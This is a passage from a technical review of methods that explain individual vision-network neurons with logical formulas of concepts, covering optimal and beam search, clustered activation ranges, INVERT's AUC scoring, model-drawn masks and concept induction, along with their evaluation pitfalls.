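An exhaustive search is slow because it treats each formula separately. La Rosa and Gilpin also calculate an upper bound for an unfinished formula, a score that none of its possible extensions can exceed. For extensions with OR, they assume that each concept still to be added contributes as much overlap as any concept could, and no new area outside the neuron's active region. They assume this separately for each photograph, so the best concept may differ between photographs. No real formula could score that well, so the bound is safe but often far too high.

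The search also calculates a lower bound, a score that every extension is certain to reach. If some formula is known to score at least 0.06, and no extension of "bed" can score above 0.05, the search can discard "bed" and all its extensions. With 1,198 concepts and a maximum length of three, this comparison removes almost 13 million formulas.

The search itself is best-first, which means that it always continues with the candidate that has the highest upper bound:

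1. It calculates bounds for every single concept and discards those that can't win.
2. It takes the remaining candidate with the highest upper bound. If that bound is only a rough one, the search replaces it with a more precise one and puts the candidate back in the queue.
3. If the candidate can still grow, the search joins it with every other concept by every connective and calculates rough bounds for the results.
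4. If the candidate is complete, the search computes its exact IoU and uses the exact counts for its parts to correct the bounds of related candidates.
5. Whenever the best guaranteed score rises, the search discards every candidate whose upper bound is below it. It stops when no candidates are left.

The rough bounds use totals for the whole dataset. Suppose a formula shares ten pixels with the neuron in one photograph and none in another, and a new concept shares none in the first and ten in the second. Joining them with AND leaves no overlap with the neuron, and calculating a bound for each photograph shows this. The totals are ten and ten, so the rough bound still allows for an overlap of ten. However, the rough bound takes much less computation because it needs one comparison instead of one for every photograph.

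The result is optimal because the search discards a formula only when another formula is certain to score higher. La Rosa and Gilpin prove that each of their bounds meets this condition. The guarantee covers only the formulas that their restrictions allow, up to the chosen length and with the given concepts and neuron mask, so a better formula may exist outside that set.

### Running times

La Rosa and Gilpin timed their search on 50 randomly chosen neurons from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They allowed up to three concepts and used a beam width of 5 for the comparisons. They used three sets of annotations: Cityscapes, which shows city streets, with 25 concepts; an extended version of ADE20K with 847; and Broden with 1,198. Only Broden has locations with more than one concept. The table gives the average number of seconds per neuron.

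| Search | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Broden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal search | 0.08 | 91 | 5,768 |
| Ordinary beam search | 2.8 | 450 | 5,929 |
| Beam search with MMESH | 10.4 | 38 | 102 |
| Beam search with the new bounds | 0.17 | 12 | 123 |

On Cityscapes and ADE20K, the optimal search computed only one exact IoU per neuron. Concepts in these datasets don't overlap, so the search's estimates for complete formulas are exact, and the first complete formula to reach the front of the queue is the best one. On Broden, the search made about 128 million estimates per neuron and computed 47 exact IoUs. It took about as long as ordinary beam search, though it covered a far larger space.

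At 96 minutes per neuron, the search that guarantees the best formula would take about 34 days for a layer of 512 neurons if it processed them one after another, as it did in these tests. Beam search with MMESH would take less than 15 hours, which makes it more practical for a quick survey of a layer.

The new bounds can also speed up beam search, with the same limitation as MMESH. They need only counts, not rectangles, so they could work on data without a spatial layout. They also handle long formulas better. On ADE20K with up to 20 concepts, beam search took 0.42 minutes per neuron with the new bounds and 26.6 minutes with MMESH.

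### How often beam search misses the best formula

On Broden, La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search did not return the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in the ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, another image classifier. These figures include cases where the two searches returned formulas with equal scores but different structures. Beam search's formula had a lower score for about 7%, 23% and 28% of neurons, respectively.

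The gains in IoU were small, so errors in the beam search hardly affect the average fit across a layer. Among neurons where the two searches disagreed, the mean rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. Averaged over all neurons in the ResNet, including the 91% for which nothing changed, the gain is about 0.0004. By comparison, Mu and Andreas gained 0.040 by allowing ten concepts instead of one.

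They can matter more for a single neuron. For neuron 56 of the ResNet, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. The optimal formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. To build it, beam search would have had to keep "table OR chair", which evidently scored too low to stay in the beam because it also covers tables and chairs outside dining rooms.

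La Rosa and Gilpin list the first nine disagreements in each network, so these 27 examples are not hand-picked. In 11 of them, the optimal formula has the same shape as the one for neuron 56, a broad OR narrowed by an AND. For one AlexNet neuron, for example, the optimal formula is "(bedroom OR living room) AND ceiling", whereas beam search found only the living rooms.

Other disagreements are trivial. For neuron 45 of the ResNet, the optimal formula is "(house AND NOT garage) OR roof", which scores 0.1633. Beam search found a formula that excludes manufactured homes instead of garages and scores 0.1632. This difference is too small to read much into the mention of garages, or to treat the optimal formula as the only reasonable description of the neuron.

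### Exclusions the data never tests

Some of the most misleading formulas involve no loss of score. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits except when they are in dining rooms. But Broden has no photograph with both scene labels, so the data doesn't show how the neuron responds to a ball pit in a dining room. Flowers do appear in dining rooms, so the data does test the exclusion for flowers.

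The optimal search instead returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin treat this formula as the correct one, and it is certainly less likely to mislead, since it applies the exclusion only where there is evidence for it. But taken literally, it is also untested, because it is true of a ball pit in a dining room. That case never occurs, and it is the only one on which the two formulas differ, as in the earlier example of the blue river. Because their scores are equal, the guarantee of a highest score gives no reason to prefer either one.

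Beam search tends to produce such formulas because it can't revise earlier steps. Once it has joined "ball pit" and "flower", any exclusion it adds applies to both. The same happened with neuron 91 of the ResNet. Beam search found "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky", and the optimal search found "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent". Both formulas scored 0.061.

Ties like these make up 17% of the disagreements in the ResNet and 27% in DenseNet. Untested exclusions may be more common than that, since the comparison misses cases where both searches return the same one. A reader can check for them by counting how often the excluded concept coincides with each of the other concepts. If it never coincides with one of them, the exclusion gives no information about that other concept.

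### Where the optimal search struggles

The optimal search becomes less practical as formulas grow longer. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, and the upper bounds become less useful because each unfilled place adds another hypothetical best concept. With no limit on length, the upper bound would approach 1 for every starting point, and the search could not discard any of them. La Rosa and Gilpin tested the search only up to length three, so the ten-concept formulas of Mu and Andreas are still not guaranteed to be the best.

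Neurons that match no formula well are also slow to process, because many formulas have similarly low scores and the search can rule out few of them early. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the optimal search only on neurons that score above 0.04, the threshold from Network Dissection. They doubt that finding the best formula is worthwhile below that score. This also makes the 39% for DenseNet less important, since even the optimal formula scores below 0.04 in seven of the nine DenseNet examples they list.

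The search is harder still on data in which nearly every location has several concepts, because it then has few exact counts to use. Mu and Andreas's sentence pairs are an example, since almost every pair contains several common words and parts of speech. La Rosa and Gilpin expect their search to be slower on such data. They suggest changing the dataset or finding tighter bounds, but leave both to future work.

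## Choosing the activations and the concepts

Researchers choose the neuron mask and the list of concepts before the search begins, and even the optimal search is guaranteed to find the best formula only for those choices. Different choices can produce a different formula for the same neuron. For example, when La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold from the usual top 0.5%, some categories of concept appeared more often in the explanations and others less often.

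### One formula for each range of activations

In preliminary experiments, La Rosa and colleagues found that a network uses several ranges of activation to make its decisions. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, therefore gives each neuron several formulas. It collects the neuron's non-zero activations over the whole probing dataset and uses k-means clustering to sort them into five groups of similar values. The lowest and highest values in each group are the ends of a range. The neuron's mask for a range is 1 wherever its activation falls within that range, and a beam search finds a formula for each mask.

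A range can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. If it runs from 2.1 to 3.4, the mask excludes a location with an activation of 5, although a simple threshold of 2.1 would include it. Mu and Andreas's method is the special case with a single range, which starts at the top-0.5% threshold and has no upper limit.

Using five ranges requires five searches per neuron, which is feasible only because of the MMESH estimate. La Rosa and colleagues chose five because using more mostly repeated the same formulas in several ranges and lowered the average score.

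The table gives their results for formulas of up to three concepts. The IoUs are for the last layer of a ResNet-18, and the other columns come from 128 randomly chosen neurons in each network.

| Range | Mean IoU, ResNet-18 | Unspecialised, ResNet-18 | Unspecialised, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
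| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

#### Unspecialised activations

The formulas for the five ranges have an average IoU of 0.15, compared with 0.08 for a single formula based on the top 0.5% of activations. The improvement comes mainly from the two lowest ranges, whose formulas are the least informative. A typical one is "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recur across many neurons.

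To test whether such formulas mean anything, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, where all five ranges received them. They concluded that these formulas are default labels, which the search returns when activations are random. They call a range with a default label unspecialised.

As in the language study, large masks can have a high IoU even when they are unrelated. If a neuron's range and an unrelated formula each cover a random half of all pixels, they share a quarter and together cover three quarters, so the IoU is 0.33. An IoU of 0.27 in the lowest range is therefore not evidence of a good explanation.

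The two networks differ in where the unspecialised activations lie. The ResNet layer replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest activations are in range 1. The DenseNet layer allows negative values, so its activations near zero fall in the middle, in range 3, which is unspecialised in 95% of cases. In both networks, activations near zero match no particular concept. But DenseNet's lowest range, which holds its most negative activations, is unspecialised in only 5% of cases. A method that examines only the highest activations would miss the concepts that those negative values match.

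#### Progressive specialisation

In layers like the ResNet's, La Rosa and colleagues also noticed that lower activations tend to match general concepts such as "building" or "sky", while higher ones match more specific objects. They call this progressive specialisation. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues give examples but don't report how many neurons behave this way. The closest figure they give is the share of unspecialised ranges, which falls from 93% to zero, but that drop only means that default labels disappear.

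They add that lower activations often surround the object that the higher ones detect. Part of this pattern would appear in any neuron, because the enlarged activation map is smooth and every peak has a ring of intermediate values around it. If the peak is on a car, these intermediate values will often be on the road.

More neurons look polysemantic when all ranges are considered. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts in at least some ranges, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the highest activations. Neuron 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Some increase was inevitable, since five formulas offer more chances for a mismatch than one. La Rosa and colleagues also describe their judgements as subjective.

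The method still needs a mask for every concept, so its formulas can only include concepts that annotators labeled. The formulas also depend on how k-means divides the activations. La Rosa and colleagues suggest designing a clustering algorithm for this purpose.

### Scoring a neuron without a threshold

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) avoids the threshold. Its method, INVERT, also needs only whole-image labels, not masks. It reduces a neuron's activation map to one number per image, normally the average, and measures how well that number separates images with a concept from images without it.

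The score is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning in terms of pairs. Take every pair made of one image with the concept and one without it. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the neuron's activation is higher for the image with the concept:

AUC(f, c) = (number of pairs where f(x) < f(y)) / (number of all pairs), with c(x) = 0 and c(y) = 1

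Here f is the neuron's activation, and c is 1 for images with the concept. Suppose two photographs of dogs have activations of 0.9 and 0.4, and three photographs without dogs have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each dog photograph with each of the others gives six pairs. The first dog photograph has the higher activation in all three of its pairs and the second in two of its three, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

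The score depends only on the order of the activations, so every image contributes to it, whether its activation is high or low. INVERT uses a beam search to find the formula with the highest AUC. Bykov and colleagues found it faster than Mu and Andreas's method because it combines labels instead of large masks. INVERT also works for neurons that have no activation map, such as those in many layers outside convolutional networks.

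#### Limiting how rare a concept may be

Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet photographs in most of their experiments. Each photograph belongs to one of 1,000 classes, and each class has 50 photographs, or 0.1% of the total. They added 473 broader concepts from WordNet, such as "truck", so one photograph can satisfy several concepts.

Without further restrictions, the formula with the highest AUC is usually a single class. Such a formula is precise but describes the neuron's response to very few photographs. INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum concept fraction, which is the share of images for which the formula is true. By default, this fraction also cannot exceed one half.

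For example, one formula for neuron 88 of a ResNet-18 is "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which is true of 0.3% of the photographs and has an AUC of 0.96. If the formula must be true of at least 0.5% of the photographs, the search returns one that covers recreational vehicles and trucks but excludes pickups. That formula is true of 0.7% of the photographs and has an AUC of 0.92. With a minimum of 1%, the formula covers public transport and motor vehicles but excludes cars, and the AUC falls to 0.82. Bykov and colleagues found the same trade-off between generality and AUC in 50 neurons from each of four networks. The formula INVERT returns depends on how general a description the user asks for, and none of the three is the single correct one for neuron 88.

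#### What the significance test establishes

An IoU of 0.05 doesn't show whether the match is due to chance. For AUC, the Mann–Whitney U test gives a p-value, the probability of a separation at least as strong as the one observed if the neuron's activations were unrelated to the concept. For neuron 592 of a vision transformer, a deliberately poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while all the explanations INVERT found had p-values below 0.005.

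A statistically significant result can still be weak. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show a concept, an AUC of about 0.58 is significant at the 0.05 level under the standard formula for the test. If 500 do, about 0.53 is enough.

The search also picks the best formula using the same photographs on which it is tested, but a p-value is valid only if the hypothesis was fixed in advance. For a neuron with random activations, about 74 of the 1,473 single concepts would pass at the 0.05 level by chance, and the search would pick the best of them. Testing the chosen formula on new images would avoid this problem.

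#### Neurons whose concept is already known

Bykov and colleagues measured accuracy on output neurons, because training fixes which class each one should detect. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT identified the right class for 73%, 82% and 87% of the neurons, and Network Dissection did so for 19–20%. In two segmentation networks, which assign a class to each pixel, the methods were nearly equal, at 98.8% against 95.1% in one and 95.2% for both in the other.

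The large gap is due more to the task than to the methods in general. A classifier's output neuron gives one number per photograph, with no location to compare with a mask, and the masks were only boxes drawn around objects. The comparison on segmentation networks is fairer, and INVERT did as well there without using masks. Hidden neurons are harder for any method because nothing in training ties them to a concept on the list.

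Bykov and colleagues also combined neurons by hand. To detect boathouses, they took the neurons that best matched "boat", "house" and "lakeside", scaled their activations to between 0 and 1, and used the minimum as the output, which is a version of AND for values between true and false. On photographs from Places365, the combination separated boathouses from other scenes better than any of the three neurons alone, so at least these labels also held on a different dataset.

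INVERT doesn't show where in an image a neuron responds. If boats nearly always appear on water, a neuron that detects water will also have a high AUC for "boat", and INVERT has no masks to distinguish the two. It also needs labelled images, and its formulas can't include concepts missing from the labels.

Neuron 154 of the ResNet-18 shows how misleading such a gap can be. INVERT first labelled it "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 photographs with artificial watermarks, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Neuron 154 is one of the three neurons with the largest weights towards the class "carton", so watermarks can affect whether the network recognises a box. The first label alone would have given a user no reason to suspect this.

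### Masks for any concept the user names

Adding "Chinese text" was easy because INVERT needs only a label for each image. For a method based on IoU, someone has to mark a new concept's pixels in every photograph. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, by La Rosa and Gilpin, automates this step. The user lists the concepts, and an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can look for objects described in words, draws the masks. The paper uses CAT-Seg for this. The rest of the procedure is the same as in Clustered Compositional Explanations.

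The user can divide the list of concepts into sets, for example one for bird species and one for body parts. Within each set, the model assigns every pixel to the most likely concept. Two concepts from the same set therefore never overlap, so joining them with AND is always false. A formula such as "sparrow AND wing" can be true only if the two concepts are in different sets.

#### Model-drawn masks against human ones

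La Rosa and Gilpin first tested whether replacing human masks with those from a segmentation model makes explanations worse. They explained 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with ADE20K's human masks and once with the segmentation model's masks for the same concepts.

| Range | IoU, human masks | IoU, model masks | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
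| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The 0.130 for range 3 is doubtful, because all three published measures for that range are identical to those for range 2. The other scores are close. They don't show that the model's masks are better in the highest range, since each IoU score measures fit to a different set of masks. A model that drew the wrong objects where the neuron happens to be active would also score well.

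The last column shows that in the highest range, where formulas are most specific, the two kinds of mask lead to the same concept only about half the time. Many of the differences are minor, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. But 19% of the concepts differed in a way that neither WordNet nor frequent co-occurrence in the photographs could explain. The model also makes clear mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin note that these are easy to spot in the photographs, but a reader who sees only the formula would miss them.

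#### When no human masks exist

The method is more useful where there are no suitable annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. For comparison, they also ran ADE20K photographs through the network and used their human masks. The average IoU in the highest range was 0.077 with the model's masks on bird photographs and 0.052 with the human masks on ADE20K.

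The individual formulas differ more than the averages do. On ADE20K, one of the best-matching concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The neuron may well be active on pool tables, but a bird classifier never has to classify them, so the formula doesn't explain how the classifier distinguishes between birds. A high IoU is useful only if the probing dataset resembles the images the network is meant to classify.

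They also tried a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, which mostly produced labels such as "bird" or "animal" that are true of nearly every photograph in the collection. When 100 people rated the formulas from 1 to 5, the fixed vocabulary scored highest (3.8) for whether the concepts were present in the active areas. For relevance to the task, the open vocabulary scored 4.3, the fixed vocabulary 2.6 and the ADE20K formulas 1.5.

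#### Revising the list

A user can inspect the photographs that activate a neuron, notice that a concept is missing and add it. Neuron 1 of the Places365 network seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K has no label for them, and the search had returned "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the formula included them and its IoU rose. The user changes only the vocabulary, so the search should leave out a new concept if the neuron doesn't respond to it.

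Even so, a user who adds words after looking at the photographs is fitting the vocabulary to those photographs. The rise in IoU would be better evidence if it also appeared on photographs the user had not seen.

This method still cannot handle some concepts that the user can name. Segmentation models are built mainly to find objects, and La Rosa and Gilpin found them weak at patterns. Mu and Andreas's detector of vertical rails would probably be hard to explain with this method too, since a model that reliably finds cradles and fire escapes may not find the rails they share. The explanation also depends on a second neural network, whose mistakes need explaining too.

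### Concept induction

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) uses concept induction to get a very large vocabulary without relying on another neural network. In concept induction, a logical reasoning program looks for a description that fits one set of examples and excludes another.

Each neuron's maximum activation was measured over 1,370 photographs from ADE20K. Photographs that reached at least 80% of that maximum became positive examples, those at or below 20% became negative examples, and the rest were ignored. Each photograph came with a list of the objects in it, and these objects were matched to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

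The descriptions are in description logic, a family of logics for defining classes and the relations between them. Let P be the positive examples, N the negative examples and K the background knowledge, meaning the hierarchy together with the object lists. The ideal description E satisfies two conditions:

- E(p) follows from K for every p in P;
- E(n) does not follow from K for any n in N.

The hierarchy allows the reasoner to generalise. If some positive photographs contain cats and the rest contain dogs, "animal" can cover them all, even if no annotator wrote that word. AND now applies to whole photographs instead of single pixels, so "chair AND table" is true of any photograph that contains both.

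Usually no description separates the examples perfectly, so the program, ECII, returns the best approximations. It ranks them by coverage, the share of all examples that they classify correctly. If most examples are negative, even a description that fits none of the examples can have high coverage. In this study every label had a coverage of at least 0.96, including many that later failed.

#### Checking the labels on new photographs

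Dalal and colleagues treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on photographs they had not used to find it. They examined a layer of 64 neurons near the output of a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. For each label, they collected photographs from Google Images and used 80% of them for a first check. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of those photographs activated the neuron.

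Neuron 1 had the label "crosswalk". Of 186 new photographs of crosswalks, 165 (89%) activated it, compared with 29% of the photographs found with other labels. A Mann–Whitney test on the remaining 47 crosswalk photographs gave a p-value below 0.00001. Neuron 60 had the label "paper towels AND jar", with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new photographs activated it.

Of the 50 neurons that were ever active on the ADE20K photographs, 20 had confirmed labels, and 19 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test. The labels for the other 30 fitted the original examples almost perfectly but didn't fit new ones well enough to be confirmed, which is a strong reason to test any formula on new images.

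The threshold for "activating" was probably well below the 80% of the neuron's maximum stated in the tables. For neuron 3, labelled "night table", 56% of the unrelated photographs counted as activating, although their median activation was 0.35, compared with 2.5 for photographs of night tables. These figures make sense if any activation above zero counted.

#### Against CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text, to choose a label from 20,000 common English words. For the other source, they gave GPT-4, a language model, lists of the objects in positive and negative photographs and asked it to name what distinguished the positive ones. They ran the same checks on new photographs for all three.

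| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Of these, passed the Mann–Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Distinct labels among those that passed | 18 | 5 | 14 |

The last row is a count of the labels in their tables and differs slightly from their reported totals of 19, 5 and 12. They conclude that concept induction performed best, mainly because it produced more distinct labels. But GPT-4 gave usable labels to more neurons, so the ranking depends on whether one values variety or the number of neurons explained. Both methods clearly did better than CLIP-Dissect in this comparison.

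The labels differ in variety because only GPT-4 could name scenes directly. Its prompt allowed it to name a general scenario, and most of its labels are scenes, such as "bathroom" or "street scene". Dalal and colleagues did not link the photographs to scene classes in the hierarchy, so concept induction had to describe scenes through objects. For neuron 8, GPT-4 produced "bathroom" and concept induction produced "shower stall AND cistern". Nearly all the new photographs for each label activated the neuron, so the two labels may describe the same response.

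Some neurons are better described by the scene than by objects in it. Concept induction labelled neuron 49 "footboard AND chain", and the neuron activated for 89% of photographs matching that label and 67% of others. With GPT-4's label, "bedroom", the figures were 96% and 36%. The two sets of other photographs were not identical, but the difference between 67% and 36% is large. It is also unsurprising, since "bedroom" is one of the ten classes the network learned to recognise.

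Dalal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of all 64 neurons together. Their accuracy was about 92% for labels from concept induction and from CLIP-Dissect, and 88% for labels from GPT-4. These results indicate that the layer as a whole carries information about the concepts, but they don't show that any one neuron has the right label.

Their strongest argument for concept induction is that a person can check the explicit reasoning steps behind every label, whereas CLIP and GPT-4 are opaque. These steps show how a label arose, but the tests with new photographs are still needed to judge whether it is right.

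#### How much an activation tells us

To be confirmed, a label needs at least 80% of the photographs that match it to activate the neuron, regardless of how many other photographs also do. The label "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road, was confirmed for neuron 43 because 96% of matching photographs activated it, but so did 85% of other photographs. Knowing that neuron 43 is active therefore barely helps to predict whether a photograph shows a central reservation.

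The journal version of this work, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues' *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, addresses this problem by attaching an error margin to each label. The margin indicates the probability that an image that activates the neuron shows the concept. This probability can be low even for a good label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show crosswalks. At the rates for neuron 1, about 89 of them would activate it, but so would about 260 of the other 900. Only about a quarter of the photographs that activate the neuron would show a crosswalk.

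For this version, Dalal and colleagues also asked people how meaningful the explanations were. People found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than the reasoner's, even though the reasoner's process is the easiest to inspect. They preferred explanations written by humans to both.

Concept induction needs no masks, but it still requires a list of the objects in each photograph and a hierarchy that contains them. The hierarchy has two million classes, but a class is useful only if some annotated object belongs to it, and objects missing from the annotations can't affect the label.

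### A vocabulary of edges and textures

Object names may also be the wrong concepts for describing neurons far from the output. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) instead uses measurements of the image itself to describe networks that classify crops, weeds, plant diseases and flowers. Earlier work had found that such networks can often identify the class from a 20-by-20-pixel patch showing little but background. On one two-class dataset, accuracy on these patches was 86–92%.

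To find out what hidden neurons respond to in such patches, they calculated 338 numbers for each patch, describing its edges, textures, shapes and colours. They divided the range of each number into intervals, so a concept is now a statement such as "the third Gabor value lies between 0.105 and 0.150". A Gabor filter measures how strongly an image contains stripes of a given width and direction. The reasoner then searched for combinations of intervals that separated patches with high activations from patches with low ones.

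They used 70% of the patches to find descriptions and the other 30% to test them. A description counted as validated if it passed a Mann–Whitney test and had a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33 in absolute value. Cliff's delta compares pairs of one matching and one non-matching patch. It is the share of pairs in which the matching patch has the higher activation, minus the share in which it has the lower one. Without ties it equals 2 × AUC − 1, so a delta of 0.33 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. The delta threshold excludes very weak associations that would pass the significance test.

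Dalal and colleagues studied five collections of images, four network designs and three depths in each network, with 50 neurons per layer. Of their 105,000 attempts, 48,013 produced descriptions that they could test. The rest produced no usable description or too few patches for a test. They validated 13,164 descriptions, which is 27.4% of those they could test and about one in eight of all attempts. Descriptions based on edges were validated most often (64.5%), followed by those based on Gabor values (60.9%). Only 4.5% of those based on brightness histograms were validated.

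The rate also fell with depth, from 40% in the middle layers to 27% in later ones and 12% in the deepest. Dalal and colleagues suggest that networks encode the visual properties of the background mainly at intermediate stages. Another possible explanation is that deep neurons respond to leaves or flowers, which the vocabulary of texture measurements cannot describe. Network Dissection had the opposite problem in the first layer of AlexNet, where Broden had few labels for what the neurons detected. The vocabulary also differed between depths, because Dalal and colleagues had a language model choose which kinds of measurement to test at each layer, and this makes the comparison uneven.

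They had also expected to learn whether networks that rely heavily on background have more neurons with validated descriptions. The sugarcane collection, where reliance was moderate, had the highest validation rate at 40.5%, and the cassava collection, where reliance was high, had the lowest at 19.2%. Five collections are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that a high validation rate indicates reliance on background.

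This version of concept induction needs only the measurements and the network's activations, with no human labels for the patches, but its formulas are harder to read. An interval of Gabor values is exactly defined, but most people would need to see example patches to understand it, and no combination of such intervals means the same as a word like "river".

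## Testing whether a formula describes what a neuron does

A high IoU shows that a formula tends to be true where a neuron is active. Treating the formula as an explanation also requires assuming that a single neuron is a sensible thing to explain, that its mask keeps what matters about its activations, that the probing dataset resembles the inputs of interest, and that the neuron is active because of the concepts in the formula rather than something that accompanies them.

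### The four assumptions

Mu and Andreas acknowledge that explaining single neurons can't reveal a concept spread across several. For example, a layer might represent dogs by having two neurons active together, each of which is also active for many other things. The search would then find a muddled formula for each neuron and miss the simple description of the pair. A reviewer of their paper considered this normal, especially in the lower and middle layers. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment is evidence against that view, at least for AlexNet. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) describes steering language models (changing activations to push the output in a chosen direction) with sets of 4 to 32 neurons spread over several layers. Those sets are surprisingly small, but a formula for one neuron would describe only a fraction of each.

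The mask treats an activation just above the threshold like one ten times higher, and it discards everything below. La Rosa and colleagues tested whether a network uses what the mask discards by removing all activations within a given range from its last layer and counting how often its prediction changed. Removing the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions. Removing any one of the five ranges produced by their clustering method changed 9.7% to 13.8%, with the smallest effect for the lowest range. Predictions clearly depend on activity that a formula for the top 0.5% leaves out, although each strong activation may still count for more, since the lower ranges probably cover many more locations.

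Mu and Andreas warn that the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that a network fails to encode a concept, because annotators may not have labelled that concept in the probing data. Formulas can also fit accidents of a particular dataset, such as exclusions that the data never test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, therefore recommend scoring an explanation on different data from those used to find it. Mu and Andreas's procedure uses the same photographs for both.

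The last assumption is the hardest to check. Aeroplanes often appear against the sky, and La Rosa and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell from a set of photographs whether a neuron responds to planes or only to planes in the sky. Masks help because they separate the plane's pixels from the sky's. But a neuron in a late layer receives information from a large part of the photograph, so its activation over the plane may still depend on the sky around it.

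### Why longer formulas score higher

As an earlier section explained, raising the limit on formula length can't lower the best IoU. The way IoU is calculated also makes it easy for an extra concept to raise the score.

Write the IoU as I/U, where I counts the shared locations and U the combined ones. Now join another concept to the formula with OR. Suppose this makes the formula true at a further *a* locations where the neuron is active and *b* where it is inactive. U already includes the *a* locations, because the neuron is active there, so only the *b* locations enlarge it:

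new IoU = (I + a) / (U + b)

This is higher than I/U when (I + a) × U is greater than I × (U + b), which simplifies to

a/b > I/U

The new concept therefore only needs a ratio of right to wrong locations above the current IoU, so it can be wrong more often than it is right. At an IoU of 0.059, the mean for single concepts in the scene classifier, it can be wrong at almost 17 locations for each one it gets right. At 0.099, the mean for formulas of ten concepts, it can be wrong at about ten.

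Suppose a neuron is active at 1,000 locations and a formula is true at 800, with 100 in common. The IoU is 100/1,700, or 0.059. Adding another concept to the formula makes it true at 320 more locations, and the neuron is active at 20 of them. The IoU rises to 120/2,000, or 0.060, although the neuron is inactive at 94% of the added locations.

Exclusions follow the same rule in reverse. If AND NOT removes *c* locations where the neuron is active and *d* where it is inactive, the score rises only when c/d is below the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, the exclusion has to remove about 17 inactive locations for each active one. A low IoU thus makes it easy to add concepts and hard to exclude them, which may partly explain why La Rosa and colleagues found that OR joins most of the concepts in their formulas.

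Adding a concept doesn't always raise the score. The neuron is active at only 0.5% of locations, so an unrelated concept would be wrong at about 199 locations for each one where it was right, and adding it would lower an IoU of 0.059. An addition raises that score only if the neuron is active at more than about 5.6% of the added locations, eleven times the rate expected by chance.

However, the search tries about 33,000 candidates at each step, and a rare concept can pass by luck. For example, a scene label that applies to a single photograph of 112 by 112 pixels raises an IoU of 0.059 if about 700 of the 12,544 pixels are active, roughly the area of three of the 49 values in the neuron's activation map. The gain would be tiny, so the search would choose such a concept only when nothing better was left, which is most likely towards the end of a long formula.

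*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) lists two common remedies, fixing the same formula length for all neurons or subtracting a penalty for long formulas. Both make the scores easier to compare, but they don't show which of the added concepts actually describe the neuron. Testing the formula on new photographs would, because a concept added due to a chance match in one photograph would usually lower the IoU on others.

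### Separating the two kinds of error

A formula can be true where the neuron is inactive, or false where it is active. IoU penalises both errors without showing which occurred. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco proposed a measure of the first kind in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021), and La Rosa and colleagues later added one for the second:

detection accuracy = (locations where neuron is active and formula is true) / (locations where formula is true)

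activation coverage = (locations where neuron is active and formula is true) / (locations where neuron is active)

Detection accuracy is the same ratio that Massidda and Bacciu used for single concepts. In the example above, the extra concept lowers it from 12.5% to 10.7% and raises activation coverage from 10% to 12%. IoU also rises, so the drop in detection accuracy would not be visible from IoU alone.

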